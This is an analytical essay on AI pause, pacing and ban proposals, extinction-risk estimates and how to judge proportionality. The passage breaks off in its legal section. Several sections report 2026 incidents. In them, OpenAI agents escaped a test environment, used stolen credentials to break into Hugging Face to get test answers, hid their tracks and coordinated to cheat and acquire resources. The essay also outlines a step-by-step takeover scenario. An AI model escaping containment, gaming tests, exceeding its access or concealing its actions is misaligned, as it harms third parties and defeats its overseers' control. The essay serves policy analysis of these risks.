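# Whether halting AI development is a proportionate response to extinction risk, and how to judge the tone of AI risk warnings

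## What do calls to halt AI development ask for?

Several companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that many researchers, including some of the companies' own staff, think could kill everyone. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, company heads and members of the US Congress have publicly called for slowing or stopping this work. Their calls have little in common beyond the worry behind them. The heads of three leading AI companies signed one that names no measure. Another would close every large computing cluster on Earth, probably for decades. The question "should we halt AI?" therefore has no single answer, because someone can support one of these calls and reject most of the others.

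Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Companies train these models first on vast amounts of data (pre-training) and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training takes enormous computing power, or compute, from specialized chips called GPUs in data centers, which is why some proposals target chips and data centers. The newest models also work as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, write and run code, and hand work to other agents.

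Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else does not qualify. The word has no settled legal meaning, and it became more ambiguous in September 2026, when the White House officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A US official who praises "Super Intelligence" may now mean ordinary AI products.

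Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it may stay hidden until a system gets more autonomy or ability. She describes a case from July 2026 in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, and OpenAI had not asked them to attack anyone.

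Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little human help. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's in-house institute in June 2026, says "We are not there yet," but reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Some people use the term only for the complete loop, in which a model builds its successor alone, and others use it for the partial speed-up already under way. In both cases, the worry is that if each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to check a model before it helps build the next.

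The argument that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone starts with a company building a system that is far better than people at science, planning, hacking and persuasion, but whose goals differ from what the company intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, energy and money, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to gather resources and resist interference, even if it did not hate humans. People would then be competing for the planet's resources with a system that plans better than they do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints a vivid version of the argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of this outcome. In it, AIs learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and raise their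 own intelligence, then develop their own technology, and finally run automated factories that multiply until they crowd humanity out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, adds that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Each step is open to dispute, and someone who accepts that every step is possible can still think the whole sequence unlikely.

### The demands, from mildest to strongest

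A halt is any stop to the development of more capable AI, whether temporary or indefinite. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A ban forbids an activity, often building one kind of system, and may allow other AI development to continue. Pacing, or a slowdown, slows the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it.

The mildest demand is a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. People with very different plans could agree on the statement because it proposes no specific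 policy. All three company heads continued to develop AI after signing it.

Other calls ask for the ability to pause later, rather than for a pause now. Anthropic's institute argued in its June 2026 paper that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) singled out this sentence as hard to take seriously, because Anthropic would keep earning billions in revenue while its competitors stood still.

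On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over more of AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

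The signatories do not all want the same thing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who signed under the name viemccoy opposed stopping. Mowshowitz thinks people with such different views could sign because the wording separates preparing to act from acting and avoids the older words "pause" and "shutdown". Soares thought the drafters gave up too much for this breadth. He accused them of soft-pedaling, because a phrase like "emerging risks" can cover both this year's hacking incidents and the end of humanity.

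Amodei went further on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he concluded that safety work could no longer keep up and wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where current law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

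Two rivals, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes Musk as saying "Dario is right" and Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis had gone further in one respect in January, when he said he would support a pause, not just a slowdown, if he knew that other countries and companies would also pause.

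Pacing AI development can fall far short of stopping it, as Amodei's first concrete measures show. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei's accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would include such speed limits, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

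The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had asked for an actual stop three years earlier. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Failing that, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Musk, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter also says, in Longterm Wiki's copy, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Taken literally, this standard is much more demanding than a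 six-month pause, because it would halt development with no end date.

The same institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which, unlike the 2023 letter, sets no fixed length for the halt. The signatories want governments to prohibit work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates among them, along with the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. The demand is narrower than the 2023 letter's in one way, since companies could keep training and selling models that fall short of superintelligence. But nobody has defined where superintelligence begins, so a company training a larger general model could always deny that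 it was developing superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level department. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the pause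 or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The US would seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

The definition of superintelligence matters more than the penalties. According to its official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to have them, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is a far lower threshold than far exceeding the best of them. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president Greg Brockman said might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at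 the human level. If he was right, the permanent ban could cover products already on sale. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives a different definition, and a court would need to know whether to apply that one, which covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

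Sanders's office also points out that companies have made their own promises to pause. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond its ability to operate it safely, Meta made a similar promise, and Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment if a model outpaced its safeguards. Each promise binds only the company that made it, and that company decides whether the condition has been met.

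Yudkowsky made the strongest demand. He declined to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. A week after the letter, he published an essay in TIME calling for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. Under his proposal, all large GPU clusters would shut down, and governments would cap the compute anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every GPU sold. He accepted airstrikes on rogue data centers as a last resort. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement for a halt.

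| Demand | Who stops | What stops | For how long | What ends it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; asks for the option to slow or pause | Open | Open | Tools still to build |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; asks for tools to slow down | Open | Open | International tools with US support, still to build |
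| Amodei, September 2026 | Nobody; frontier companies slow down | Nothing; capabilities advance more slowly | No date | No fixed condition; companies take time to make models safe | Evaluators inside companies, later laws and agreements |
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The date | Voluntary, then a government moratorium |
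| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Indefinite | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | No mechanism |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026: pause | Developers under US law | Advanced AI development | Until the condition holds | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | Prison, corporate death penalty |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026: ban | Developers under US law; other countries by agreement | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Permanent | Nothing | The same penalties, destruction of systems, export controls |
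| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Every country, militaries included | Large training runs and GPU clusters | Indefinite, perhaps decades | A solution to the safety problem | Treaties, chip tracking, force as a last resort |

The order is only rough. Amodei doesn't ask anyone to stop, but he hopes that slowing down would add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the six months the 2023 letter called for.

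### Pacing, pauses and the news

Press reports often lose these distinctions. In its June 2026 paper, Anthropic asked for the option of a slowdown. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, accurately reported that Anthropic wanted laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models start to build their successors. The same day, Engadget's headline for Moon (2026), *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*, presented this preparation as a proposal to slow down. Tech Times' *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on AI Development* (2026) went further, saying that the company hoped a worldwide hiatus would "take effect soon". In September, an agency report in The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026), described the June paper as a call "to slow or suspend development". A reader who followed only the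 headlines would think that Anthropic had asked for a pause in June and retreated to pacing in September, when its demand had in fact grown stronger.

In similar coverage of the November announcement, an AI-generated summary on the Straits Times page calls the six-week delay to pre-training a "pause". The Reuters text below it uses that word only for the general release of new models. Neither measure amounts to a halt in development, because a company can hold back a release while it uses the model internally, or put off one training run while it continues research on the next.

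Pacing rules and pauses are easy to confuse partly because a pacing rule can be tightened until it becomes a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a rule that would make companies use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves less for building better models. The effect depends on the share required. A 50% minimum would slow development, while a 100% minimum would leave no compute for research on new capabilities and so would effectively be a pause, even if it weren't called one.

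### Arguments that reach one demand and miss another

In much of the argument over "the pause", critics direct objections to one proposal at supporters of another. Responding to the July statement, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait "if the US labs pace themselves". That is a serious question for any slowdown by American companies alone, and for the Sanders-Casar pause, which would bind US developers while international negotiations were still under way. It has less force against the July statement, whose signatories asked for an international effort because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Yudkowsky's proposal would bind China too, so the question there is whether China would agree and whether anyone could enforce the deal.

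In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf objects to Amodei being in charge of slowing AI development. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to regulate, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This objection applies strongly to voluntary pacing and to standards that companies agree among themselves. It gives no reason to reject a pause that Congress writes and a public agency supervises, and a supporter of the Sanders-Casar bill could agree with most of it.

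The charge that safety talk protects market leaders also fits some proposals better than others. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made it against Amodei's September essay, which he read as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. It applies to a pause on training as well, since companies would keep selling the models they already have. It doesn't fit a shutdown of all large GPU clusters, because that would take away the machines the leading companies use to serve their customers.

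Arguments in favor have the same limits. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research supports a waiting period or a cap on automated research, but does not by itself support a permanent ban. The extinction argument supports stronger measures. If a superintelligence would be fatal whenever it arrived, a delay of a year or two helps only if somebody solves alignment in that time. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has reason to want the prohibition proposed in 2025 or Yudkowsky's shutdown. Convincing proof that alignment works would remove the main reason for both, but it would not lift the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill. The official summary gives no condition for lifting that ban, and Sanders also objects to a handful of companies deciding humanity's future, which no technical result can resolve.

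## How likely is extinction, and can the estimates guide policy?

The likelihood of extinction partly determines how strong a measure the extinction argument can justify. AI researchers often state their estimate as a p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Published numbers range from a fraction of 1% to 50%, and a few people call extinction overwhelmingly likely without giving a number. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are estimating different outcomes, such as everyone dying or people losing control of AI, over different periods and with different assumptions about how careful the companies will be.

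### Estimates from 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade". This estimate is unusually clear because it specifies an event and a date, but he gave no upper bound or method. His colleague Samuel Marks spoke more loosely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. One possibility is that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Someone might think this is much more likely than extinction, so we can learn little about either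 outcome from a single estimate that covers both.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, is far more pessimistic. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and he wants a pause now. He doesn't say when this would happen, but thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim that the figure is precise. It reflects basic disputes about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. But ignorance alone doesn't produce 50%, because someone equally ignorant could split the route to extinction into five independent steps, give each a 50% chance, and arrive at about 3%. Irving's figure has to rest on his views about what AI will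 be able to do, what goals it will have and how people will act.

Paul Christiano has given several estimates in ten weeks, and they depend heavily on how the event is defined. He helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. He wrote that most people could die after that, so these aren't estimates of extinction. He called the numbers a way of stating subjective beliefs and said they weren't based on a model.

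He gave higher numbers in November. In a Toronto lecture, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026), he put the chance that AI misalignment would disrupt ordinary life within a year at maybe 20%, either because "you are dead or enslaved" or through collateral damage. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Days later he said on a podcast that the risk of a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

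A newspaper could therefore print 4%, 10%, 20% or 50% as Christiano's estimate and quote him correctly each time. The 20% includes collateral damage, and the 50% assumes that nobody takes precautions. He had grown more worried, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. But the increase from 4% to "more like 10% than 1%" may be small, because 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio.

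Older estimates by prominent people have the same problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the top of the range. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to spare us if people rush to build it. They don't claim certainty, and they compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might still save him.

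### Panels, surveys and a tournament

The people quoted so far chose to speak, and most of them chose their careers because they already worried about AI. Surveys reach a wider group. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the most recent one, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly political ones). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That would be more than 800 million deaths, but still far from extinction.

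The answers depended heavily on the speed of progress. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. The figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk is higher in that case because fast progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. Some doubted that such a catastrophe would ever happen, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act first.

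Hubinger is much more pessimistic than this panel. He puts the chance of total extinction within a decade above 10%, while the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, sees a 5% chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2050. The panel closed in June, before the breach of Hugging Face and the autumn's warnings, so its members' current estimates are unknown.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, earlier survey, conducted in the fall of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each respondent was randomly given one of three wordings of the question. The median answer was 5% for the probability that "future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and it was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% when the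 question asked about human inability to control AI systems causing the same outcome.

Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, and it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the median answer doubled when the question named a mechanism. The averages were 16%, 14% and 19%, far above the medians, because a minority gave very high numbers. Every version also included disempowerment, so none of them measured extinction alone.

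Wording affected other estimates even more. The same researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but not to be able to do every job until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be smaller.

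The respondents may also not be representative, since only 15% of the people contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that such framing promotes the idea of a threat. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, responds to the concern about selection in its methods *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

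That last result is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5%, but weaker evidence that the 5% is a meaningful estimate of the risk. People who can barely remember thinking about a subject have no special insight into it, and they may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts estimated 12% or more,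 while three quarters of the superforecasters estimated 1% or less.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up experiment with 22 people that deliberately paired those who disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

| Who | When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
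| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | All humans die | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | October 2026 | All humans die | No date | About 50% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, in Constantin | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
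| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Fall 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | Median 5% or 10%, by wording |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

### What the tournament's short-term forecasts revealed

Nobody can check an extinction forecast for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. They include several on AI, and both groups had expected much slower progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The domain experts had given that a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given what actually happened 24.6% on average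 and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Faster AI progress than the superforecasters expected doesn't necessarily mean that they greatly underestimated the risk of extinction. An extinction forecast combines the chance that superintelligence arrives by the forecast date with the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at roughly 0.4% by giving the first a 40% chance and the second 1%. Even if faster progress pushed the first number to 100%, the forecast would rise only to 1%, a third of the experts' median. Most of the gap between the two groups could lie in the second number, which no benchmark result tests directly. Faster progress might raise that number too, for the reason the 2026 panel gave, but how much is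 again a matter of judgment.

The two groups scored almost the same across all the resolved questions. The superforecasters did worse on AI but better on some other questions, such as the cost of green hydrogen. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of long-term risk.

Pessimists have also done well at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance to advanced AI having "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The participants' median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right, which makes it hard to dismiss them as merely carried away by hype. But accurate forecasts of next year's test scores don't show that they are right about whether a superintelligence would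 kill us.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should give these probabilities no weight. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (the reference class). Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids they have never seen strike, because small impacts are common and physics links an asteroid's size to how often such asteroids strike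 and how much damage they do. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the governments that regulate it.

The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record, but they argue mathematically that a track record can hide large errors about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The second forecaster vastly exaggerates rare dangers. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. For a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to expose the error grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which rewards the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the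 Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts for the same floor.

Testing forecasters only on very rare events would require far fewer forecasts. But a good record on shipwrecks and earthquakes would be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk, so the lack of a reference class undermines this solution too.

They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages estimates near 0%, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom carry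 the burden of proof. In their view, a government that limits what people may build must give them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not enough.

In September 2026 the engineer Jake Gold made a similar complaint about Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He points out that most people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic as an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such events. This is a fair point about how people interpret the number. Axios notes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

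All of this holds up well as an argument against precise estimates, and the tournament's later results strengthen it. There is no good reason to treat Hubinger's 10% as better established than 3% or 30%, and a law that took effect when the risk passed 5% would be absurd.

### Why discarding the numbers doesn't settle the question

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restricting development would raise it. That prediction has no reference class or settled theory behind it either.

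A government can't avoid the problem by ignoring the estimates, because policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, as AI Impacts argues in defense of its survey. A legislature that lets development continue is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept, or as though a halt would not reduce it. It may be right, but it makes that assumption whether or not anyone writes down a number, and writing one down at least lets other people challenge it. The burden-of-proof argument doesn't remove the assumption, because it concerns who should bear the consequences of being wrong, which the next section discusses.

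Wide disagreement does not make the risk small either. The two groups in the follow-up experiment gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. If we think one group is right but have no idea which, the sensible figure is the plain average, about 10%. To get below 1%, we would have to be more than 95% confident in the skeptics. If we instead treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity, each off by some unknown factor, the geometric mean is more natural, and it gives about 1.5%. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of about 6.5, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false precision. But a regulator of aircraft or reactors would not call either answer negligible.

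The weakness of this averaging is that anyone who announces a 50% chance of an alien invasion could force us to prepare for one. We avoid this by giving such a person almost no weight, because he has no evidence. So the estimates can't replace the arguments they summarize, and we still have to judge whether the reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe deserve more than a few percent of our confidence.

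The published estimates also don't show how much a halt would change the risk, which is what a decision about a halt most needs. A second reader of the essay raised part of this problem. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody will try to deflect it, but AI has no comparable baseline because the companies that create the danger also work on control as part of making a usable product. Christiano's estimates vary with how careful the companies are. Hubinger's and Irving's headline figures have no counterpart for a world in which AI development stops. Even the 2026 panel compared fast and slow progress without asking what a government could achieve by forcing progress to slow.

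In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct, and it explains why he thinks even a small chance of helping is worth mathematicians' time. But nobody knows whether a given project would cut the risk by 0.1%, by a thousandth of that, or not at all. That uncertainty matters little for research, which is inexpensive and unlikely to do harm, but it matters more for a worldwide halt, which would be expensive and might do harm.

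### What the incidents of 2026 add

These arguments are mostly about missing evidence, so the agent incidents of 2026 are relevant. The best known is the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks, according to a Reuters explainer, Geo News' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who want development stopped, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. They also note that OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and that later investigation showed the attack to be worse than the first announcements implied.

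Several links in the extinction argument are therefore no longer hypothetical. In these incidents, models on real networks sought resources, evaded restrictions and hid what they had done because it helped them score well. Christiano connects this to the way companies train agents by rewarding them for results. Such training could teach an agent to undermine human control whenever that brings more reward, and he thinks the incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

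The later links remain untested. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get test answers, and it is unclear whether such behavior would grow into a lasting aim to take power. They faced one company's defenses, and people eventually stopped them. Reuters found no major case of an AI intentionally harming humans. To kill everyone, a system would have to defeat people who know about it and are fighting back, and a break-in that nobody was watching for is little evidence of whether it could.

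How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what that person would have expected anyway. In his Toronto lecture, Christiano said the past months had brought roughly what "we might expect to see shortly before something really bad would happen" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Those events are evidence of a coming catastrophe only to the extent that they would be less likely in a safe world. Suppose such breaches are four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, a person who started at 20% should then move to 50%, and one who started at 0.12% should move to about 0.5%. A skeptic could also reject the factor of four, because companies that supervise capable agents weakly would suffer break-ins in either world.

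A year without incidents would be just as hard to interpret. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that better grading of agents' work and fixes for the tricks they use to earn reward will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

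## What makes a drastic measure proportionate?

A government that accepts some chance of extinction from AI still has to decide whether stopping development would be an overreaction. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have different tests for severe measures, and a halt can pass one and fail another. The result also depends on the kind of halt, because a two-year pause takes much less away from people than a permanent ban.

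### The legal test

Courts in many countries apply the principle of proportionality when a government restricts a fundamental right. A halt would restrict several, including the freedom to do research and the right to use one's own property. *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality* describes the most common form of the test, in which judges ask whether the restriction is a useful means to a legitimate goal (suitability), whether a less intrusive means would further the goal (necessity), and whether the burden on the right is proportionate to the benefit (balancing).

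Preventing everyone's death is clearly a legitimate goal, but supporters of a halt often have other goals too. Senator Sanders, for example, also wants to stop a handful of companies from deciding humanity's future. A court would have to judge that goal separately, because it might call for breaking up the companies rather than halting their research.

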